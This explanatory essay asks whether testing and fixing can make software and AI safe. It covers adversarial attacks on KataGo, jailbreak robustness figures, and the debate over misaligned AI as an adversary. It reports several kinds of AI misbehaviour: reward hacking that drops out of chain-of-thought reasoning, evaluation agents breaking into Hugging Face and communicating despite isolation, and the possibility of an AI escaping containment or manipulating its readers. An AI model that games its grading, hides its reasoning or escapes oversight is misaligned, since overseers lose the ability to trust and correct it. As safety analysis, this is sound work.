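A proof of functional correctness shows that code matches an algorithm, so it provides no evidence that the algorithm is strong. Zinzindohoué and colleagues did not address that question in their work on HACL*. Other researchers prove that breaking a cryptographic method would require solving a mathematical problem, such as finding the secret number by which a known point on an elliptic curve was multiplied, given the result. They assume the problem is hard, mainly because skilled people have tried for decades to solve it and failed. These failures are better evidence than years of ordinary use because the people who tried were acting as adversaries, but their value as evidence depends on how skilled those people were.

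Researchers now also use AI to look for cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist forgery by quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected systems in use.

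On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

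A verified implementation of an affected algorithm has the same weakness, because it computes the algorithm correctly. Patching the code cannot help, so users have to switch to another algorithm. Such changes have been slow. Ahman and colleagues recall that the world took more than five years to abandon the hash function SHA-1 after attacks on it became feasible. They designed EverCrypt so that a program can change its hash function by editing one line, although every other program it communicates with must also support the new one. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards several years from now, but now aim for the first half of 2027. Those standards include ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so moving faster also means relying sooner on new code such as libcrux.

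## Trained AI models show the same gap

Programmers wrote the software discussed so far, but a training program produces a neural network by adjusting millions of numbers or more until the network does well on a vast set of examples. Training resembles debugging in that each mistake leads to a correction, and the network becomes more reliable on inputs like the ones it trained on. If the theory of debugging carries over, rare failures should survive training, where an adversary could find them.

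The board game Go is a good place to look for this gap. The best programs play far better than any human, and a failure is easy to recognize because the program loses.

### Beating KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trained mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. When the search examines 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Amateurs and professionals had practiced with it since 2019, and as far as anyone knows, none had found a serious weakness.

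Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win, and it learned only from its own moves. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use the numbers inside the network. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

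Their first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then wrote a rule by hand that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

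They repeated the attack on the patched program, this time using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and got a quite different attacker. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. More search helped KataGo, but even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

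The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its method from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs it had never trained against, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

### Three attempts at a repair

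KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated KataGo. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training, and also tested two others. The first was a simulated nine-round arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The second was a different network design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and its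 developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge. The researchers therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. This program reached the level of top human players.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
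| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from both attacks added | Ring attack, trained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
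| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker from outside the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rules against repeating a position. This was a new kind of weakness, but most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Human players see these variations as nearly the same and find them about equally easy to answer. KataGo evidently learned to handle the rings it had seen but not the general idea, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

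The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played it. Because a different kind of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training caused it. A program that trains only against itself is unlikely to reach positions that neither side would choose, much as FFmpeg never encountered a frame with 65,536 slices in ordinary video.

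The repairs helped somewhat. After nine rounds, the new attacker nearly always lost once KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and further training did not help the attacker. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually raise the computing needed to exploit KataGo beyond what is practical. In the arms race, though, finding each attack took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist it, so the defender's main difficulty was discovering new ones. Volunteer software projects in 2026 had the opposite problem, because more bugs were reported than volunteers could fix.

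### A decade of adversarial examples

About ten years before KataGo's defeat became widely known, researchers found the same problem in image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to a person, could make a network mislabel it with high confidence. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2024) shows an altered picture of a cat that a network labeled as guacamole with 99% confidence.

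Carlini, a security researcher who later worked on Anthropic's bug searches, pointed out that such failures are much easier to find than bugs in software. Training adjusts the network's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, and an attacker can use the same procedure to adjust the picture's pixels so that the errors increase. This doesn't work on a compiled C++ program, so people have had to hunt for its bugs one by one.

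Defenses still kept failing, often because their inventors had tested them badly. Carlini's example came from a leading security conference. The defended classifier got 92% of ordinary pictures right and about 100% right under its inventors' own attack, which should have made them suspicious. Carlini changed one character in the code so that the attack pushed in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defenses on a standard set of small pictures improved steadily until 2020 but hardly at all over the next four years, by which time researchers had written about 9,000 papers on the problem.

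Carlini expected language models to be harder still. An image of a cat has a correct label, but nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model has given dangerous instructions and 0 otherwise. Text is also made of separate words, which an attacker cannot adjust by tiny amounts. This makes automatic attacks harder to run and may make defense easier, but it also makes a failed attack weaker evidence that a defense works. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but that he knew of nobody who could do this for a language model. A year later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that attacks adapted to each defense also got past published defenses for language models.

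### How well refusals hold

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its refusals and other safeguards. These safeguards work well against people who simply ask. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 nearly always responded harmlessly to single harmful requests and seldom refused harmless ones.

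Persistent attackers do much better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) said that its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had tested. However, jailbreaks were taking more work to find. Experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. Protection was much weaker for many other subjects, and a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

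The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the price of a universal jailbreak in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In July, its researchers ran the same automated attacks on four leading models. They found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. This is close to the 1993 proposal by Littlewood and colleagues to measure security by the attacker's effort. But FAR.AI's estimates assume an attacker who puts in little thought. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

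*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found a large difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns totaling 50,000 attempts, while attacks that adapted to the model's answers succeeded far more often. The overall success rate fell from 5.76% against Opus 4.8 to 2.72% against Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% against the minor update Fable 5.1, partly because the update was more willing to answer at all. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is compatible with the higher success rate because most successful attacks give an attacker little that is new or dangerous.

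### Forecasting rare behavior

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. As Butler and Finelli showed for aircraft software, a short test without failures gives little assurance about such a long run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from each test.

A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer once. The researchers therefore estimate each query's probability p of producing the harmful behavior, instead of recording a single pass or failure. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the largest p. Let Q(n) be the value of p that one query in n reaches or exceeds. They found that, for large n,

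−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−d),

where C and d are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, gives some reason to expect this form.

Suppose that Q(100) is 0.0045% and Q(1,000) is 0.67%. The value of −log Q has then halved from 10 to 5. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, Q(10,000) will be about 8% and Q(100,000) about 29%. Each of the 1,000 test queries would be unlikely to fail if the developer tried it once, but the method forecasts that a release with 100,000 queries will include one that fails more than a quarter of the time. Reliability growth models extrapolate only from observed failures, while this method also uses the failure probabilities of queries that didn't fail in testing.

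The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error. They also predicted fairly well how often unusual instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not match what a model does in real tasks.

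To save computing, most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a less compute-intensive way to estimate the probability of harmful answers in general.

The forecast assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, so it can cover an attacker who keeps generating prompts by one method. The researchers give the example of using 100 failed jailbreaks to predict whether any of 100,000 similar ones will work. An attacker who changes the method after each failure is no longer sampling from that distribution, and can reach a prompt that random sampling would not produce in the product's lifetime. For example, a forecast based on KataGo's games against itself would have drawn on very few rings, if any, but the attacker steered almost every game toward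 one.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and did not study adaptive attackers or changes in how people use a model. The alternative is to search deliberately for the worst input, but such a search can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use and miss serious ones by searching the wrong inputs. A developer who wants to know about both reliability and security needs to use both methods.

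### Fixing something that nobody wrote

Repairing a trained model is often harder than repairing software, partly because the people doing it often lack a specification to check against. An overflow in a C program is clearly an error, but people may disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outsider claimed to have broken the model shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The company has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, because developers and governments had not agreed on one.

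A precise specification would not be enough to prevent such exploits either. Go has exact rules for who wins, but KataGo still lost to adversaries because nobody can check its play in every position.

A trained model also has no faulty line of code to correct. Wang and colleagues could fix the early passing with a handwritten rule outside the network, but they had no such rule for the ring. They found a few parts of the network that responded very differently when they changed a single stone to break a ring. This is a clue to where the mistake lies, but it is far from a correction.

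Companies do something similar to the passing rule when they add a classifier to a language model. The classifier is a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and companies can update it without retraining the model. Anthropic sets its classifier to block even requests that only come close to being dangerous, and accepts that this stops some legitimate work. But a classifier is itself a trained model, so attackers can look for dangerous requests that it fails to detect.

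Retraining sometimes fixes more than the cases it targets, which a software patch rarely does. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker by training on a small number of hand-picked positions. The nine rounds of training also made KataGo harder to beat for an attacker it had not faced in training.

Retraining can also fix less than people hope, or cause damage elsewhere. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining reduced successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. But a new attacker then found a different weak point, and the network's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. Old test results keep some of their value in ordinary software because unchanged functions usually behave as before, but retraining can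 change any part of a network's behavior. An update can even lose protection that the previous version had, as Fable 5.1 shows. Developers therefore have to repeat their attacks on every new version.

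## Does test-and-fix fail against a misaligned AI?

In the attacks on KataGo and on language models, an outsider chose the inputs. Some researchers worry more about the AI system itself being the adversary. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A capable enough one could look for situations that its developers' tests did not cover, as an attacker does with a program.

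The argument that test-and-fix methods would then fail has four premises:

1. Testing a system in the situations its developers expect leaves rare failures in place.
2. A strong optimizer, meaning a system that searches effectively for ways to achieve its aims, seeks out situations that serve those aims, including untested ones.
3. A misaligned AI would be a strong optimizer compared with its developers.
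4. Nobody could repair some of the resulting failures afterwards.

If all four are true, the methods that made software reliable will not make such an AI safe.

The argument grew out of computer security. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged AI researchers to adopt the "security mindset", the habit of assuming a design is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. He wanted them to fix even failures that seem absurdly unlikely, because such a failure means the design is wrong somewhere and a powerful AI might expose the mistake. Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, asked for designs that hold up against an intelligent search for loopholes. Pace (2019), in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, distinguished building a useful system from building one that stronger optimizers cannot exploit for their own ends. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds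 Where Iterative Design Fails*, examined how the usual engineering loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it can break down.

### Rare failures and deliberate tests

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Adams's data, the OpenBSD bug and KataGo's rings all involve rare failures that persisted through extensive ordinary use or training.

But developers can also test situations they do not expect to meet. Wentworth reasoned that if iterative design works for AI, people will probably be fine, so safety research should concentrate on the cases where it fails. Critics answer that iteration can fail in one setting and still succeed in another. Waiting for problems to appear in products might be hopeless against a deceptive AI, but iterating on purpose-built test beds might still teach people how to prevent deception. For example, researchers can train a small model to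 deceive and see which methods detect it, or tell a model to evade a monitoring system and then improve the monitor.

Test beds help only with problems that somebody has thought of. Wentworth imagined asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The design works as promised and people build it everywhere, but nobody asked whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. More tests of the generator's output would not have revealed that danger.

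A milder case has already occurred. Many developers watch for misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This works less well if the model can control what it writes there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it did not yet exist.

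The critics are right that iteration does not simply work or fail. But this does not refute the first premise, because developers can anticipate more situations than they used to and still miss some.

### What software lacks: training that selects for hidden failures

Software bugs do not adapt to tests, and debugging does not make the bugs it misses harder to find. Training an AI to pass a test can make its remaining failures harder to find, because training changes the whole system in whatever way raises the score, and one way to raise the score is to fail only in cases the test does not cover.

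Wentworth compared this to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some programmers will fix bugs, but it is easier to stop the program from reporting them. Customers then have as much trouble as before, or more, and the executive can no longer see it. Wentworth thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors highly rated ones, does the same thing by rewarding mistakes that people overlook. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much of this, credits the method with real improvements, such as models that follow instructions more consistently and invent fewer facts. Both can be right, because training can correct some mistakes while hiding others, as the executive's scheme does with bugs.

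A small calculation shows how the selection works. Suppose a model can attempt a programming task honestly, which earns 0.6 points on average, or take a shortcut that merely makes the tests pass. The shortcut earns 1 point if nobody notices and loses 1 point if somebody does. If the chance of detection is d, the shortcut earns on average

(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d,

which is more than 0.6 whenever d is below 0.2. Training therefore discourages shortcuts that the checker catches more than a fifth of the time and encourages all the others. A better checker lowers the number of profitable shortcuts, but those that remain are the ones it is worst at catching.

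Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a real case of this kind of shortcut, which developers call reward hacking. In one training run, a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's chain of thought. Between the beginning and end of the run, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

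If the signs of hacking in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the admitted hacks would have seen a modest improvement, and someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large one.

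This was a small run that Google did not use for any product. There is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, because talk of hacking stayed about constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning. But the run does not show that the model was trying to hide anything, since selection can produce the same pattern without that intention, as in Wentworth's company, where nobody needs to plan a cover-up. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

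The same accident happened during the training of Claude Mythos, when a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed, and a separate, smaller error had affected Opus 4.6. This exposure makes the models' reasoning weaker evidence of good behavior, though it does not prove that they learned to hide anything.

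These cases make an encouraging result harder to interpret. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported on December 6 that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Test-and-fix should produce this result, and the improvement may well be real, but how much it means depends on whether the measure of cheating was independent of the training. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers one way to get an independent measure. Its programming tasks contain planted loopholes, so a program can detect when a model uses one, whatever the model writes about it. The benchmark also tests whether a warning about known loopholes stops models from using ones that the warning does not cover.

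Researchers are also trying to measure the selection itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A developer might use it to find out why a bad trait is spreading and remove the cause instead of penalizing the symptoms.

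### Seeking out untested situations

Ordinary traffic almost never reached OpenBSD's bug, but an attacker could reach it at will. The second premise is that an AI with aims of its own would similarly exploit gaps in its developers' tests. Pace illustrated this with a bridge. An imperfect bridge might fall down, but a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong aims might, unlike the bridge, look for its own weak points, hide them from inspectors and wait for the best moment to fail.

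Better monitoring does not automatically solve the problem. Pace imagined a prison where inmates work in the offices. If the guards start watching office block 17, the inmates do better work there and move their tunnel to block 18. The prison becomes more useful, but it is no more secure until the guards can see everywhere. Developers can already read every number inside a neural network, but they understand only part of what they see, and harmful reasoning could continue in the part they don't understand.

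An incident in July 2026 gives the premise some direct support. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that hundreds of agents were involved and had been communicating with one another although they were supposed to be isolated. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. The evaluation's designers had evidently not planned for agents that would attack another company to find this out. But the agents' goal was close to their assigned task, and people discovered the break-in. The incident is good evidence that capable agents go outside the situations their designers expected when doing so seems to help, and much weaker evidence that they have hidden long-term aims.

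Pope responds to the premise by arguing that a weakness matters only if the system moves toward inputs that trigger it. Any person would act badly under enough pain, hunger or exhaustion, but we do not conclude that everyone has bad values, because decent people try to avoid such situations. He expected it to be much easier to build an AI that avoids inputs that would corrupt it than one that no input can corrupt. Early chatbots already generated text saying that they did not want outsiders to manipulate them, though such text is weak evidence of how a model will behave.

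This is largely compatible with the premise, because a capable AI would search for ways to keep its aims if they were good and to carry them out if they were bad. The disagreement is about whether developers will build an AI with good aims or bad ones.

### Does training create an opponent?

Pope's main objection is that the comparison with computer security does not hold during training. In security, a defense that stops 99% of attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers notice what gets through and switch to it. Pope argued that training is a mathematical process that turns data into a network, with no attacker looking for ways around the developers' methods. A technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is therefore, in his view, very nearly a complete solution. He agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but he did not think developers need security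 thinking to avoid creating one, any more than parents need it to raise children with good values.

He also warned against borrowing intuitions from other fields. Doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tank will probably destroy the rocket, while doubling the size of a neural network usually works and often makes it more robust. This is a fair warning against expecting software history to repeat itself exactly. But KataGo's defeats and the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak tests showed that robustness against attack has been harder to achieve.

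One reply is that training, even if it is neutral, is still a search for a network that scores well on a particular measure with particular data. If many different networks would score well and only some of them have the intended aims, choosing the measure and the data badly produces an adversary, so developers need to think about that choice beforehand. The main disagreement is over what share of the high-scoring networks have the intended aims. Pope thinks that models trained on large amounts of human writing learn enough about what people mean to fill in the gaps in their instructions. He has some evidence for this, because language models have become much better at it as they have grown.

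A 99% success rate leaves each new system with a 1% chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the chance that 100 systems in a row are all aligned is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, developers would need about 300 successes without a failure, and they would have to be able to tell a success from a system that only looks like one. They train far fewer frontier systems than that, and each differs from the last. Failures may not be independent, though, and a technique that succeeds because its designers understand it should do better than these estimates.

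In the comments on Pace's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reached a similar position from the optimistic side. He thought that developers need very low failure rates but face no adversary until a random failure creates one. Until then, they have a reliability problem, which should be easier than a security problem. But it is the kind of reliability problem that Butler and Finelli described, in which the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate with any practical amount of testing.

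Shah also listed several ways in which the danger might never arise:

- People might agree not to build such systems, or to build only limited kinds.
- Powerful AI systems might turn out not to have explicit goals, much as people often don't.
- AI might make people more capable at the same pace, so that no system is ever far ahead of them.
- Slightly smarter systems that are aligned might help to design the next ones, and so on upwards.
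- Ad hoc fixes might be enough, though he did not much like this argument.

He said all of this assumes gradual progress, and that he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump. Any one of the listed outcomes would be enough to keep the third premise from holding, so whether it holds is a matter of probability.

Other critics think the premise has too little evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. They are not neutral, since they were defending their own work in AI against critics who say it is dangerous. Their complaint is partly fair, because nobody has observed an AI that is both misaligned and more capable than its developers, though ideally the question would be settled before anybody does. Tests of current models give mixed results. According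 to Dragan and Popa, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google had built to tempt it, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

### Iterating from a partly corrigible AI

A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown and helps people find its faults. If developers could build a mostly corrigible system, they might use it, despite its flaws, to make a better one. Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, asked whether this approach is certain to fail.

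His example is Yunna, a fictional AI from his novel *Red Heart*. Yunna is about as capable as a very intelligent person and runs as thousands of cooperating copies. She thinks in text that people can read, and specialists study her internal workings and set traps to see whether she misbehaves. Training rewarded her for shutting down when asked and for reporting any copy of herself that proposes a plot. The training examples contain mistakes, so she has learned a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility. She behaves well in familiar situations but might not in very different ones.

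Harms went through Wentworth's reasons for expecting failure and grouped them into three. He put the chance that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the project at 25%, the chance that hidden problems would at 50%, and the chance that confusion about what corrigibility means would at 70%. The chance of avoiding all three is then

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

He offered this as thinking aloud. The multiplication assumes the three dangers are independent. If they tend to occur together, the chance of success could be as high as 30%, and if they tend to occur separately, it could be close to zero. Harms considers the plan reckless and disputes only Wentworth's certainty that it cannot work.

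His hope comes mainly from starting with an AI that is mostly corrigible. Such an AI would look for flaws in itself and report them, which would help the developers with problems they cannot see. Wentworth replied that training cannot select for this, only for answers that read as though they came from honest self-examination. Those answers may be easier to produce than honest self-examination itself. People do something similar when they settle on an answer and then make up an account of how they reached it.

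Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A student who solves one equation may have memorized it. A student who solves harder ones alone, with no way to cheat, and can explain the principles in an essay probably understands algebra. Each test could mislead, but together they are evidence. Developers might be able to learn about an AI's aims in the same way, for instance by convincing some copies that nobody is watching.

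Wentworth thought that this rarely works in practice, because people who rely on indirect measures usually misunderstand how those measures relate to what they care about. He would rather ignore such a measure than be misled by it. That seems too strong as a general rule, since doctors and biologists learn a great deal from indirect measures. But Google's training run suggests he is right about measures that training acts on. The model's talk of hacking was a useful sign until training acted on it, and then it became misleading. Indirect measures that developers keep out of training are more reliable, at least until the AI can recognize the tests.

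### Failures that nobody can repair

A company can patch a browser after an attack. The fourth premise is that some failures of a powerful AI would leave nobody able to make the repair, because the AI might prevent people from correcting it or the damage might already be too great. Pace criticized the AI scientist Yann LeCun for saying that competent developers could prevent bad behavior they had not foreseen by adding new terms to an AI's objective. LeCun's claim assumes that the developers notice the problem in time. By the time the owners of a hacked government computer discover the problem, the intruder is already inside and acting against them.

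Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he objected to treating this as if they could learn nothing from earlier failures. Researchers can test theories and tools on smaller systems that misbehave in similar ways. Nothing stops working if companies go ahead without solving the problem, and he thought this lack of forced feedback made it much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for scientists.

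Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. It rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor, 17% as significant and 3.4%, or 121 incidents, as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model assigned the ratings, and users are more likely to post about strange or infuriating events than about dull ones. Still, developers plainly get many warnings from failures that do little harm.

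It is hard to know whether these lessons apply to a misaligned AI. KataGo's early failures were visible and did little harm, and the rules of Go are exact, yet the repairs covered little beyond the cases people had seen. An AI that behaved well until it was in a position to act would be even harder to fix, since it would be much like a planted trapdoor that opens only for one password.

Some harms are also slow to appear. Wentworth's example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly and passed its tests. A test that revealed the harm would have had to run for decades on a whole population, which is in effect what happened. This case also counts in Christiano's favor, because people eventually noticed the harm and removed the lead. It supports the fourth premise only if an AI could do lasting damage faster than people could recognize it, and the arguments about sudden jumps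 in ability matter most here.

### If the premises hold only in part

The premises could be only partly true. For example, training may produce mostly well-behaved systems and occasional bad ones, or an AI may be misaligned but not much more capable than its developers. In such cases, ordinary testing would be useful but inadequate, and three methods from software security would help.

Developers can test with a stand-in adversary, a person or program that searches for situations where the AI behaves badly, instead of testing the situations they expect. A search by a weaker adversary gives limited assurance about a stronger one, just as weeks of fuzzing gave limited assurance about V8. The search can also take far more resources than the repair, as it did in the KataGo arms race. Developers also have to keep some of the attacks out of training, because once a model has trained on all of them,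 passing them is little evidence of how it will behave in other situations.

Guarantees that rule out whole classes of failure do not depend on anticipating the adversary's choices. Nobody knows how to specify good aims, let alone prove that a neural network has them, but developers can prove things about the ordinary software around the network. They could run an AI's code on a verified kernel that gives it no access to certain files, or require a password for a dangerous action and prove that the program never acts without it. Yudkowsky warned that a password-checking program like this could be correct in every respect the proof covers and still reveal the password through the time it takes to reject a wrong guess.

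Containment limits the damage when other methods fail. Developers could isolate an AI much as seL4 isolated the camera software in the HACMS drone. The quality of the barrier matters a lot, since the agents in the July incident were supposed to be isolated too. A contained AI may also be unusually good at finding holes in the barrier. Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor.

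Even perfect isolation would leave an AI one way to do harm, because it is useful only if people read and act on its output. Yudkowsky thought that an AI much more capable than its readers could probably manipulate them, since human minds have no security guarantees. He therefore regarded containment as a second line of defense, behind building an AI that does not want to do harm.
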